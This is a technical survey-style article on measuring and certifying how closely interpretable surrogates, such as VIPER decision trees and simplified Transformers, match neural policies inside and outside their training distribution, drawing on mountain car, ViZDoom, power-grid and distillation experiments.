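# Certifying that an interpretable surrogate matches a neural policy outside its training distribution

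## Neural policies, their surrogates and what a certificate must state

A policy is a rule that maps each state of a system to an action. For example, it might map the angles of a robot's joints to the motors to drive, or the load on each power line to the switch to throw. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its choices by trial and error, the policy is now usually a neural network, and its rule is encoded in thousands or millions of numerical weights that people can't interpret. A common remedy is to record what the network does in many states and fit a simpler policy to the record, such as a decision tree, a rule list or a linear formula. This fitting is called distillation, the network is called the teacher, and the simpler policy is called a surrogate.

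Engineers then read the surrogate to learn how the network behaves, or prove a property of the surrogate and attribute it to the network. Both uses assume that the two policies act alike. The usual check compares them on held-out states from the same runs that supplied the fitting data, so it does not show how closely they agree in other kinds of states.

### A task with two state variables

Mountain car, a test problem that goes back to Andrew Moore's doctoral thesis of 1990, is small enough to draw on paper. An underpowered car sits in a valley and has to reach a flag on the hill to its right. In Gymnasium's *Mountain Car*, the version in a standard library of test environments, the state consists of two numbers, the position $x$ (from −1.2 to 0.6) and the velocity $v$ (from −0.07 to 0.07). At each step the policy picks one of three actions $a$: push left (0), coast (1) or push right (2).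 The next state follows from

$$v_{t+1} = v_t + 0.001\,(a_t - 1) - 0.0025\cos(3x_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + v_{t+1}.$$

The term with $a_t$ represents the engine's force and the cosine term represents gravity. Around $x = 0$, gravity pulls the car back two and a half times as hard as the engine can push. Driving straight at the flag therefore fails, and a good policy first reverses the car up the left-hand slope to gain speed.

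A reward is a number that the environment returns after each action, and training seeks a policy that maximizes the total. Mountain car gives −1 per step, so the total is minus the number of steps. A rollout is one run of a policy from start to finish, and the number of steps in it is the horizon, $H$. Here a rollout ends when the car reaches the flag at position 0.5 or after 200 steps. Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network with 1,419 parameters that reached the flag in all 100 test rollouts, with a mean total reward of about −154.

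Every rollout starts the car at a position between −0.6 and −0.4 with zero velocity. On a plot of velocity against position, the possible states fill a rectangle, while the starting states form a horizontal line one ninth as wide. From that line, a trained network steers the car through much the same loops each time. In *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees*, Dhebar, Deb and colleagues (2020) plotted 10,000 states from such a network. These states cover the rectangle less thoroughly than their number suggests, because they come from only 92 rollouts, all successful, of about 109 steps each.

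### How VIPER extracts a tree

The simplest form of distillation is behaviour cloning, which records the network's states and actions during rollouts and fits the surrogate to them. One wrong action can carry the surrogate into a state that the network would never have entered. The record holds no example for that state, so another error is likely, and the errors compound. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced DAgger, which corrects this by collecting states from the surrogate's own rollouts and labelling them with the network's actions. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) built on DAgger to obtain VIPER, which has become the standard way to turn a network into a decision tree.

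1. Roll out the current policy $M$ times and record every state it visits. In the first pass the current policy is the network itself, and from then on it is the latest tree.
2. Query the network for its action in each recorded state.
3. Add the new pairs of state and action to the pairs from all earlier passes.
4. Draw a training set from this pool, picking each state with a probability proportional to a weight $w(s)$.
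5. Fit a new tree to the training set with CART, a standard tree-growing algorithm, and return to step 1.

$N$ passes produce $N$ trees, and cross-validation selects the best. For the video game Pong, Bastani and colleagues used 80 passes of ten rollouts each.

The weight is what sets VIPER apart. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the total reward that follows if the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the network decides every step after that, and $V(s)$ for the total if the network also decides the step in $s$. Then

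$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

the loss from the worst available action. In mountain car this is a number of steps: how much longer the car takes to reach the flag after one worst-case push. A state in which every action leads to the same total gets weight zero, and the tree may do there as it likes. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, give a motive for such weighting from financial trading, where buying or not buying matters little for most of the day and a great deal at the few moments when the price jumps.

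VIPER therefore minimizes a weighted loss rather than plain disagreement with the network. Bastani and colleagues illustrate the difference with an artificial example in which an agent starts in the middle of a corridor. The network moves the agent left and, at one particular cell, turns it down to a reward of $H$. A surrogate that always goes left misses that turn, so it disagrees with the network in only one step out of $H$ but collects nothing. A surrogate that always goes right disagrees in all but one step, but reaches a reward at the far end that is less than $H$ by a constant smaller than one. Always-right has the lower loss under VIPER's weighting, even though it agrees with the network far less often.

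The weighting produces smaller trees. VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes to reach the perfect score of 21 in Pong, while DAgger, which counts errors without weighting them, needed 7,967 nodes. VIPER's trees also grow on harder tasks. For half-cheetah, in which a simulated robot learns to run, the regression tree had 9,757 nodes and earned a reward of 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189.

Earning about 96% of the network's reward, as in that last result, does not make the tree readable. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, object to node counts as a measure of readability because a single decision passes through only one branch. They separate the effort of following one decision from the effort of reading the whole policy. A balanced tree of 9,757 nodes would settle each decision in about thirteen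 comparisons, which a patient reader could follow, but it would still have nearly 4,900 leaves. The reward also does not show how often the tree and the network choose similar actions, since two controllers can run equally fast with different gaits.

Many networks provide no $Q$ values, including those trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), one of the most common training methods, so what a "VIPER tree" is depends partly on what replaces them. Bastani and colleagues substitute the logarithm of the probability that the network gives each action. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026), which uses VIPER as a baseline, substitutes the margin between the network's two highest-scoring actions. Both substitutes reflect how strongly the network prefers an action, which need not match how serious a mistake would be. Dispoto and colleagues point out that VIPER also has to query the network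 throughout, so it cannot work from a fixed log of past decisions.

### Fidelity needs a named distribution

Fidelity is the share of states on which surrogate and network choose the same action. For a network $\pi$, a surrogate $\hat\pi$ and a distribution $D$ over states,

$$F_D(\hat\pi, \pi) = \Pr_{s \sim D}\big[\hat\pi(s) = \pi(s)\big],$$

and the fidelity gap is $1 - F_D$, the rate of disagreement. In practice one draws states $s_1, \dots, s_n$ from $D$ and counts the matches. Where actions are continuous, such as a force or a steering angle, exact matches hardly ever occur and a distance takes their place; *ORCAID* (2026), a rule-based surrogate method, uses the mean squared error between the two outputs and reports it separately from the ratio of rewards.

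Fidelity carries the subscript $D$ because it is defined only for a given distribution, just as an average height is defined only for a given population. Published work on mountain car uses several distributions. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, report 81.3% for their tree on a held-out test set. Dhebar and colleagues report 91.2%, averaged over ten runs, for small trees with nonlinear rules on states from rollouts. Dahlin and colleagues count matches on a 100 by 100 grid over the whole rectangle of states, so a state that no car ever enters counts as much as the bottom of the valley. The percentages are not comparable, since the networks and trees differ too, but even for one tree and one network, different distributions would generally give different values.

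Suppose a surrogate matches the network on 99% of a region that makes up a fifth of the rectangle, and nobody has tested the rest. Its fidelity over the whole rectangle could then be anywhere from 19.8% to 99.8%.

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measured fidelity inside and outside the training range, though for regression rather than control. A network learned to predict Californian house prices from districts in the middle 80% of the income range, and a linear surrogate imitated the network. Eshbaugh scored fidelity by $R^2$, the proportion of the variation in the network's output that the surrogate reproduces. It was about 0.65 in both the middle range and the top tenth of incomes, but 0.289 in the bottom tenth, although both tails lay outside the training range. Some of the drop may come from the measure itself, since $R^2$ divides the error by the variance of the network's output,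 which can be small in a narrow slice of incomes. Either way, the $R^2$ for the middle range was not enough to predict the $R^2$ for a given tail.

A surrogate's owner therefore has to decide where it will be used. Its domain of use is the set of states where someone intends to rely on it. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) includes faithfulness on an explicit "use set" in its design goal, and advises authors to flag regions where a global surrogate is unreliable. When the domain of use and the test distribution coincide, held-out fidelity is enough to show how well the surrogate matches the policy. The difficulty is with states in the domain of use that are rare or absent in the test data.

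### How a state comes to be off-distribution

States can be missing from the data for different reasons, and the reason affects what evidence anyone could gather about them. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee et al., 2018) sorts states by how a policy could reach them. On-policy states are those the trained policy enters with more than some small probability. Off-policy states are those that some other policy would enter from the same start. Unreachable states are those that no policy enters. The paper studies how well a single agent performs. Comparing two policies in an environment that may change requires treating three cases separately.

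In the first case, the surrogate reaches states that the network does not. For example, a tree might coast for a few steps on the right-hand slope where the network would push. The car then stalls at position 0.3 with almost no velocity, whereas the network passes through that position only at speed. If the fitting data came only from the network's rollouts, they contain no similar states. VIPER addresses this case by repeatedly rolling out the tree. These states are the easiest to test, since anyone who can run the surrogate in its environment can collect them.

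Other states appear only after the environment changes. The hill may be steeper, the engine weaker or the starting range wider; Gymnasium lets the user alter the starting range with a single option. Both policies then reach states that neither has encountered before. Witty and colleagues show that even a small change can disrupt a network. In Amidar, a maze game in which the player scores by tracing line segments, they filled in one segment before the start. This left the agent at least as close to finishing the level as usual, yet its reward fell by an order of magnitude. A tree fitted to the agent's ordinary play would have had no examples of this failure in its training data. Testing for such changes requires guessing them in advance or waiting for them to occur.

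Finally, there are states that no rollout reaches under the given rules. For example, a car at position −1.2 moving right at 0.07 would, by the equation of motion, have been at −1.27 one step earlier, beyond the left-hand wall. The rectangle contains many such points. Disagreement there does no harm in operation as long as the rules hold, but a grid test counts it, as does a proof that quantifies over the whole rectangle. Changing the rules can also change which states are reachable, as in the Amidar example with the filled-in segment, where no player could begin from that position in the original game. *Explore-Go* (2024) argues that training an agent on more of the reachable states makes good performance in unreachable ones more likely, because the agent has less chance to rely on accidental correlations. That argument is about performance, though, and two policies may both perform well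 in an unfamiliar state while choosing different actions.

### Replacing the network and explaining it

How much a disagreement matters depends on which policy will be deployed. Bastani and colleagues, in the 2017 paper, distinguish deploying a readable model from keeping the complex one in service and using an extracted tree to explain it. If the surrogate replaces the network, its own reward and safety matter in the states to which its actions lead, and its operator can measure these directly. If the network stays in service, the surrogate's fidelity matters rather than its reward, both in the states the network will meet and in any others that people use the surrogate to ask about. In the corridor example, always-right would be the better replacement for the network, but always-left explains it better, even though it gets the one decisive cell wrong.

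Real surrogates can also replace a network well while explaining it poorly. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a PPO network to reconfigure a simulated 14-bus power grid and distilled it into a tree with 100 leaves. The tree chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states. Over 100 held-out episodes, it earned 23.3% more reward than the network and kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 episodes, against the network's 37. The tree is therefore a better controller, at least in that simulator, but it is wrong about the network's preferred action in more than one test state in five. It also relies mainly on which element connects to which busbar, while the network relies mainly on how heavily the lines are loaded. One leaf, which always prescribes the same switching action, holds 89.6% of the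 samples, so a good part of the 78.3% agreement may come from a rule that barely depends on the state of the grid. The data also came only from stressed states, with at least one line above 85% of its limit, so the figure doesn't measure agreement in calm states.

Dhebar and colleagues found that a tree can agree with the network less often yet succeed at the task more often. In lunar lander, a task with eight state variables and four actions, deeper trees fitted to ordinary rollout data agreed with the network on 81.7% of test states and completed 48% of landings. Trees of the same depth, fitted to data with equal numbers of each action, agreed on only 71.5% but completed 93%. In mountain car, a tree that differed from the network on about 8.1% of states still reached the flag in 99.8% of episodes. Dhebar and colleagues infer that some decisions are not crucial to control. That helps anyone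 who wants to replace the network, but the tree is still wrong about what the network does in the states where they differ. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes the wider pattern, the Rashomon effect, in which many models perform almost equally well while relying on different features and structures.

With continuous actions, a surrogate can succeed at a task while behaving visibly differently from the network it is meant to explain. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a tree achieved a perfect success rate, balancing a pole for 1,000 steps in each of 50 consecutive episodes. But the network applied finely graded forces, while the tree switched abruptly between a few fixed levels and kept the pole swinging between two angles.

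Good offline scores do not guarantee a good replacement either. *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse* (2026) studies a compressed robot policy, which is itself a neural network rather than an interpretable surrogate. On recorded trajectories, its scores for gripping and direction of movement were 0.996 and 1.000 times its teacher's, so it passed the checks a practitioner would apply before deployment. Its performance collapsed when its own actions determined what it observed next.

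Verification through a surrogate belongs with explanation, because the conclusion is meant to hold for the network. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) uses this method with trees of about 1,800 internal nodes per agent. A proof about a tree covers the network only where the two agree. In the VIPER experiments, Bastani and colleagues checked a 31-node tree for a simplified version of Pong and found a starting position from which the tree loses the ball, a fault the original network did not have. This mismatch produced a false alarm, but if the network failed where the tree did not, a proof that the tree is safe would miss the failure.

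### The four parts of a certificate

A certificate is a statement that bounds the fidelity gap over a named domain. To be usable, it must specify four things: a quantity, a domain, a confidence level and its assumptions. The quantity is the measure being bounded, such as the share of states with different actions or the largest difference in force. The domain is the set or distribution of states to which the bound applies. The confidence level is the probability that the procedure used to produce the certificate yields a correct bound. A test on random states can produce a wrong bound by chance, but a valid proof over every state in a region cannot. The assumptions are the conditions that must hold for the other three parts to follow.

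For mountain car, a complete certificate might state with 95% confidence that the tree and the network choose different actions in at most 3% of the states that the network visits from the standard starting range. It would also state the conditions that the tester drew the rollouts independently and that nobody has since changed either policy or the environment. A certificate for the states that the tree visits would cover a different set of states and need different data. The original certificate would no longer apply if the starting range were widened.

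Reported fidelity figures usually supply only some of this. The multi-agent verification study, for example, computes fidelity as the share of matches on 20,000 held-out pairs of state and action. This defines the quantity clearly and implies that the domain is the distribution that produced the pairs. If the pairs were independent draws, the margin of error at 95% confidence would be below one percentage point. But successive states in an episode resemble one another, as the 92 loops behind 10,000 mountain car states illustrate, so pairs from the same episodes carry less information than the same number of independent pairs. The margin of error therefore depends on an assumption about sampling, which cannot be determined from the percentage alone.

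A theorem can supply all four parts without comparing the surrogate with the network. Bastani and colleagues proved in 2017 that, given enough samples, their extracted tree agrees with the tree that the same greedy procedure would grow from unlimited data on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs, with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The domain is a distribution that they fitted to the training inputs, and the stated assumptions are a bounded, continuous density and no ties between the best splits. An extracted tree can match this ideal tree almost perfectly and still often disagree with the network, if the ideal tree does so too.

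Statisticians faced a similar problem when they began replacing slow computer models of physical systems (simulators) with fast statistical models (emulators). An emulator predicts the simulator's output and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. The network corresponds to the simulator and the surrogate to the emulator, except that an ordinary decision tree attaches no uncertainty to its actions.

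## Experiments that measure fidelity inside and outside the training distribution

A decision tree returns an action for every state, including states unlike any in its fitting data. To measure its fidelity in unfamiliar states directly, an experimenter can query the tree and the network there and count how often they choose the same action. A clean experiment would hold both policies fixed, measure fidelity on held-out states from the usual rollouts and on states from another named source, and report the difference.

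Few published experiments measure how closely a readable surrogate matches a neural policy separately inside and outside the training distribution. Work on mountain car tests decision trees in unfamiliar states but pools those states with familiar ones. Experiments that separate the two mostly use other teachers and students, such as game scripts and language models, so their results apply to surrogates only by analogy.

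### Mountain car on a grid

In 2020 Dahlin and colleagues scored readable surrogates over the entire state space of mountain car. They recorded 1,500 rollouts of their network and kept equal numbers of states for each of the three actions, which left 167,085 labelled states. To these they fitted two kinds of tree, each at depths from 2 to 9. A hard tree is the ordinary kind, in which every node compares one variable with a threshold. In a soft tree, each node $i$ combines all the variables $\mathbf{x}$ into a probability of taking the right-hand branch,

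$$p_i(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\mathbf{x}^\top \mathbf{w}_i + b_i)\big),$$

where $\mathbf{w}_i$ and $b_i$ are learned weights, $\sigma$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and a larger $\beta$ makes the choice more abrupt. Each leaf holds a probability for every action.

The study compares the trees with the network in three ways. Agreement is fidelity on the 100 by 100 grid of states. Value error concerns what happens after the first action. From each of 400 starting states, on a coarser grid of 20 by 20, Dahlin and colleagues ran both policies and recorded the total rewards, $\hat V_{\pi}(s)$ for the network and $\hat V_{\hat\pi}(s)$ for the tree. The error over $m$ starting states is

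$$\frac{1}{\max_s |\hat V_{\hat\pi}(s)|}\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(\hat V_{\pi}(s_i)-\hat V_{\hat\pi}(s_i)\big)^2}.$$

Finally, they measured each tree's mean reward over 100 ordinary rollouts.

| Measure | Hard trees | Soft trees |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the fine grid | Rises steadily with depth | Highest at depth 5, lower for deeper trees |
| Value error on the coarse grid | Rises slightly with depth | Changes little with depth |
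| Mean reward in ordinary rollouts | Matches or slightly exceeds the network's from depth 7 | Below the network's at every depth, closest at depth 5 |

The best depth for a hard tree therefore depends on the measure: agreement was highest for the deepest tree, value error was lowest for a shallow one, and reward improved little beyond depth 7. Dahlin and colleagues conclude that agreement predicted reward better than value error did in this task.

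Agreement can improve while value error worsens, because value error, like VIPER's weighting, depends on how much a mismatch lowers the return. A deeper tree could remove many harmless mismatches but introduce a few that lower the return substantially, although the study does not examine whether this happened.

The grid tests states outside the training distribution, but it yields a single percentage for the whole rectangle. A rise in that percentage may come from better imitation along the network's usual loops or from more agreement in the empty regions around them. Agreement in the empty regions is partly luck, because nothing in the fitting process makes a hard tree extrapolate the same way as the network. The tree divides the rectangle into smaller rectangles, one per leaf, and the outer ones extend into corners that no rollout entered. In such a corner, the tree's action depends on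 data from elsewhere in the same leaf, while the network's action depends on how its weights extrapolate. Reporting separate percentages for the grid cells that the network visits and those it does not would have distinguished the two cases with almost no extra work.

An appendix on cart-pole, a task in which a cart balances an upright pole, shows the same difficulty. A hard tree with only six parameters earned the maximum reward, and for soft trees neither agreement nor value error tracked reward closely. Dahlin and colleagues suggest this is because every rollout starts within 0.05 of zero on each variable, so the grid probably covers many states that a competent controller seldom reaches.

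Their third task, a racing game played from images, came close to testing fidelity in a changed environment. They trained one network on each of three tracks (elliptical, square and zigzag) and distilled each network into trees. From depth 16, the trees matched their networks almost perfectly on validation frames. But those frames were a random tenth of the frames from the same ten episodes that supplied the fitting data, so most were nearly identical to frames used for fitting. The study does not report how well a tree from the elliptical track agrees with its network on the zigzag track.

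### States that the student reaches by itself

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, measured agreement between a teacher and its student both on states the teacher visits and on states the student reaches on its own. Their teacher is a hand-written script and their student is a small neural network, so they did not test an interpretable surrogate of a neural policy, but such a test needs the same kind of measurement.

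The task comes from ViZDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom. The player turns, sidesteps and fires at approaching enemies. The script reads the enemies' exact coordinates and aims at the nearest one. The student reads a short sentence that gives the side, angle and distance of up to three enemies, with angles rounded to 3 degrees. It learned from 300 games that the script played. The game runs in real time, and when a decision arrives late, the previous action continues.

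The student chose the script's action 98.4% of the time on the script's own states, but only 88.8% of the time in 60 games that the student played itself. The fidelity gap grew about sevenfold, from 1.6% to 11.2%, although neither the student nor the script had changed.

These figures cover only decisions made with ammunition left. Between 44% and 51% of the decisions with an enemy in view came after the bullets had run out, when the script keeps shooting even though firing has no effect. Including them would have changed the percentage for the same two policies. The average also combines actions with different error rates. The student almost always matched the script's sidestepping and firing, but when the script turned right, the student turned left in about a fifth of cases.

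Shin and colleagues also checked how unfamiliar the student's states were. Among sentences from its own games with an enemy in view and ammunition left, about half (49.2% in one round of games and 47.8% in the next) did not occur in the training data, compared with 8.0% of held-out sentences from the script's games. Exact novelty is a crude measure, because a new sentence may differ from a familiar one by only a single angle bin, but the contrast is large.

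They then retrained the student with two rounds of DAgger, each adding the states from another 60 games. On 100 new games, with the same schedule of delays imposed on every player, the original student disagreed with the script in 22.7% of its decisions and the retrained one in 14.9%, a difference of 7.8 percentage points (95% interval 6.0 to 9.6). A second student, trained on the same data with a different random seed, disagreed in 13.8%.

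The 22.7% comes from other games and an imposed delay, so it does not revise the earlier 11.2%. Each student was scored on the states it reached, so retraining changed both the policy and the distribution of states used to score it. The rate at which students departed from the script in their own play fell from 22.7% to 14.9%, but this does not measure how much the student improved on any fixed set of states.

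The gap could have causes other than unfamiliar states. The retrained student had seen more data, so Shin and colleagues trained a control on the original games plus 92,725 further rows from the script's play, the same number DAgger had added. The control hit with 77.2% of its shots, against 84.8% for the DAgger student, so the volume of data alone does not explain the gain. Late decisions might also have pushed the student into odd positions. But on a second computer, where fewer than 0.1% of the game's time steps passed without a decision, the student's choices still lowered its hit accuracy by 5.6 points, compared with 6.3 on the first.

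Underfitting may explain part of the gap. The first retrained student reproduced only 74.0% of the labels collected in the first round of its own games, counting states without ammunition, even though it had trained on them, so these states may be hard to learn. The student's input could also contribute, because two situations with the same sentence can call for different actions. When the script had to decide from the same rounded sentences, its hit accuracy did not measurably fall, but that test covered only hits.

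When a readable surrogate disagrees with the network, the remedy depends on whether the states are unfamiliar or difficult. If a tree disagrees because it has no data from the states it reaches, VIPER's repeated rollouts should help. If the network's rule there is too intricate for a tree of that size, much of the disagreement will remain even with more data from those states.

The study also shows that a held-out set can easily duplicate the fitting data. When the script played, 200 random seeds produced only 103 distinct games, and 98 of the seeds led to the same game. Splitting by seed would have put copies of that game in both the fitting and held-out sets. Shin and colleagues therefore grouped identical games and treated each group as a single unit when computing their intervals.

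### Simplified Transformers on unfamiliar brackets

In ViZDoom, the shift arose from the student's own behaviour. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tested several shifts designed in advance. It used Transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In the tests, they predict the next symbol in a given text, so their outputs do not affect the next input, as a control policy's would.

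In the main task, the model has to predict closing brackets in strings of balanced brackets, where each closing bracket's partner lies at least ten positions back. This requires finding the most recent bracket that is still open. The strings use 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten deep in training. The trained models have two layers. In the second, the model compares a vector for the current position (the query) with a vector for each earlier position (the keys) and draws most of its information from the positions that match best, a weighting called attention.

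Friedman and colleagues simplified only this step and left the rest of the model intact. One simplification collects keys and queries from 1,000 training strings and keeps only the few directions in which they vary most. A second replaces each key or query with the centre of the nearest cluster. A third, one-hot attention, uses no data and directs all attention to the best-matching position. Researchers use such simplifications to work out what algorithm a network has learned, so each simplified model serves as a surrogate.

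The simplified model, reduced to four dimensions, made nearly the same predictions as the original on strings whose pattern of opening and closing had occurred in training. On strings with new patterns, the original remained almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably from the original's. Anyone judging the original by this simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalizes. At depths 11 and 12, just beyond the training limit, an eight-dimensional version failed in some cases where the original succeeded.

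One-hot attention produced the opposite error. The simplified model matched the original on both familiar and new patterns and diverged only on strings with deeper nesting than in training. On those strings, the original was about 75% accurate and the simplified model was slightly more accurate, so a reader relying on the simplified model would have overestimated the original.

A proxy can do worse or better than the original on new inputs, because a simplification may remove something useful or something harmful. Keeping only the directions of greatest variation preserves coarse features, such as whether a bracket sits at an odd or an even depth. It loses finer distinctions between depths, which account for little of the variation in the sample but which the original needs for new patterns. One-hot attention removes a weakness by attending only to the highest-scoring bracket. At great depths,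 the original often gives the correct bracket the highest score but spreads enough attention over other brackets to make the prediction wrong. On familiar strings, neither the fine distinctions nor the spread of attention makes much difference, so both simplified models look faithful.

CART adds a split to a decision tree when the split reduces error on the fitting data. If the network's response to some variable matters only in states that are rare in those data, the tree will probably have no split for it. The tree will then do worse than the network in those states if the response is useful, and better if it is a defect. In the second case, anyone who reads or verifies the tree to find out how the network might fail will miss the defect.

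Friedman and colleagues also tested larger models, trained on Java functions to predict the next character of code. They compared these models with simplified versions on Java and three other programming languages. Predictions matched less often in the unseen languages, but there was no discernible drop on Java functions with deeper nesting than in training. Agreement fell most for words that had appeared earlier in the same function, where simplifying a single attention component lowered it to 75% on Java and as little as 61% in the other languages. It fell less for whitespace and keywords, which can be predicted from nearby text.

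These comparisons include only characters that the original model predicted correctly, so they can show where a simplified model loses an ability but not where it improves on the original, as one-hot attention did with brackets. The models are also small, and the study simplifies one component at a time, whereas a surrogate tree replaces the entire network and shares none of its weights. The size of these drops therefore cannot be applied directly to trees.

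### Disagreement on ordinary test data

A drop in agreement under a shift means little without a baseline, because students often disagree with their teachers on familiar data too. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distilled image classifiers into students with the same architecture and found that the students could still disagree substantially with their teachers, even though a perfect copy was possible.

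On a simple task, recognizing handwritten digits, a small network reached over 99% agreement with its teacher after learning from several hundred thousand labelled images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, a larger network agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on fewer than 80% of test images, even with 50,000 synthetic images added to the distillation set. When the teacher was a group of five networks, the best of many ways of varying the images gave 86% agreement.

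Stanton and colleagues considered two broad explanations for why students disagreed with their teachers. The distillation data might not have been enough to determine the teacher's behavior, so that many different students fitted the data equally well, or training might have failed to find a student that fitted the data at all. More varied images improved test agreement only slightly, which counts against insufficient data as the main cause. Agreement on the distillation data was also poor. In one experiment, it was 79% after 300 passes through the data and only 83% after 5,000.

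To confirm that training was at fault, they started students at points between random weights $\theta_r$ and the teacher's final weights $\theta_t$,

$$\theta_s = \lambda\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\theta_r.$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.25 or below, training converged to a student that disagreed substantially with the teacher. At 0.375, agreement jumped to almost 100%. The method could therefore find a matching student, but only from a starting point that already contained much of the solution.

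Decision trees do not face this obstacle in the same form, because a tree without a size limit can reproduce any consistent set of labels by splitting until each leaf holds a single action. The difficulty with trees is that their size is limited and that many trees fit the same data but differ elsewhere. The study also found that adding noise images or images from outside the distribution to the distillation set made the students worse on every measure, including agreement on ordinary test images. This result may be more relevant to trees. A tree capped at 100 leaves could face a similar trade-off, since any leaf it uses for unusual states is unavailable for common ones.

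High agreement can also arise without successful imitation. Suppose three independently trained classifiers are right on 55%, 75% and 95% of test cases. The first and third can agree on at most 60% of cases, while the second and third must agree on at least 70% because both are usually right. Stanton and colleagues tested for this effect by training students to imitate a different teacher and measuring how often they agreed with the original one. Many agreed with it nearly as often as the students trained to copy it. The same control would work for policies. If a tree distilled from one mountain car network agrees just as often with a second, separately trained network, its score reflects what any competent policy does and is little evidence about the first network in particular.

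### Fidelity and accuracy move apart

In the CIFAR-100 experiment, enlarging the distillation set raised students' agreement with a single teacher but lowered their accuracy, because the students had started out more accurate than the teacher. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, and so more accurate than a student trained alone, enlarging the set raised both agreement and accuracy.

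*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2025) qualifies this result by varying the amount of data available to the student. With a tenth of CIFAR-100, a student trained on the true labels reached 35% accuracy, and one trained on the teacher's outputs scored about 25 points higher. With all the data, the advantage shrank to about two points. Compared with students trained on true labels from the same amount of data, the distilled students that gained most in accuracy across dataset sizes also gained most in agreement with the teacher. Lanzillotta and colleagues therefore attribute much of the benefit of distillation to closeness to the teacher, whereas Stanton and colleagues had stressed that the two were independent. Agreement still stayed below 100% at every dataset size.

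The two findings are compatible. When data are scarce, the teacher is far more accurate than a student trained without it, so copying it helps. When data are plentiful, the two are about equally accurate, and the student's deviations can be improvements. Copying also helped less when students were trained on only the teacher's top choice instead of its full set of probabilities. A tree fitted to the network's chosen actions has the same disadvantage, because it is trained only on top choices.

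Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, found no dependable link between a student's performance and its agreement with the teacher in language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The rank correlation between the two was negative on all six sets of mathematical problems, clearly so on two of them (−0.63 and −0.37), and was not statistically significant on any of the eight sets of commonsense questions. Agreement is therefore a poor guide to performance across a mixed collection of students, but these students differ in size and training method, so the correlations cannot isolate the effect of copying the teacher more closely.

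Two surrogates of a control policy can also earn nearly the same reward while differing in how often they agree with it. In the power grid study, Dmitruka and Freivalds distilled their network into a single tree and a random forest of 100 trees. The forest matched the network's preferred action in only 63.3% of test states, against 78.3% for the tree, yet each kept the grid running to the end in 59 of 100 episodes, and their mean rewards differed by less than 0.1%. Part of the forest's low agreement may come from the labels, because the study sampled three actions from the network's probabilities in each state, so the same state could have contradictory labels. In ViZDoom, a student's rate of disagreement in a game was also only weakly related to its loss of hit accuracy there, with correlations of 0.24 or less.

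### Readable surrogates under a changed environment

Few experiments appear to report agreement between a network and a readable surrogate after the environment has changed. Eshbaugh's study of house prices is one of the closest, although it concerns prediction rather than control. Its fidelity scores held steady at high incomes and fell at low ones. The steady score at high incomes did not mean that the network was still reliable there, since the network's error rose from 0.519 in the middle range to 0.927 in the high-income tail. Because of this rise, the linear surrogate's error went from 0.199 higher than the network's to 0.086 lower.

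The low-income result is also ambiguous. Eshbaugh defines the score as the fit of the best linear surrogate over a given domain, but the paper does not state whether the surrogate fitted to the middle range was reused in the tails or a new one was fitted in each tail. If it was reused, the low score measures how badly an existing surrogate transfers, which is what a surrogate's owner would want to know. If a new one was fitted, the low score means only that no linear surrogate fits the network well there.

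Recent work on policies mostly uses familiar states. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) ran trained game-playing networks for 1,000 episodes per game and fitted trees and linear models to every state the networks visited. This data suits their aim of having the surrogate reflect the agent's actual behaviour. But in the maze game Ms. Pac-Man, one of the three networks took the same action throughout its recorded play. A surrogate that always returns that action would score 100% on that network's data. The score would be correct for the visited states but would not show whether the network acts differently in unfamiliar ones.

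*ORCAID* measures error on test data, and *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* compares the tree and the network on the same offline states. Neither evaluation includes an altered environment. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* uses held-out state-action pairs. Dmitruka and Freivalds tested on 100 new episodes of demand and generation, but on the same 14-bus grid. They warn that their tree's rules, which depend mainly on how the grid is connected, may generalize poorly if the same connections occur under different electrical conditions. Testing this would require little more than changing those conditions in the simulator, querying both policies in the resulting states and reporting their agreement.

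Such a test would settle the matter for the conditions it included, but the existing experiments give no reason to expect the result to extend to others. In the bracket experiment, the four-dimensional model and the one-hot model both looked faithful on familiar strings. Only the one-hot model still looked faithful on new patterns, and it diverged under deeper nesting. In the code experiment, changing the programming language reduced agreement, but deeper nesting did not. Neither a high score on familiar data nor a small drop under one shift was enough to predict the drop under the next. The experiments show how much agreement fell under the shifts they tested, but the drop under an untested shift depends on how both policies behave in states where nobody has compared them. Any bound on that drop therefore has to rest on an assumption about those states.

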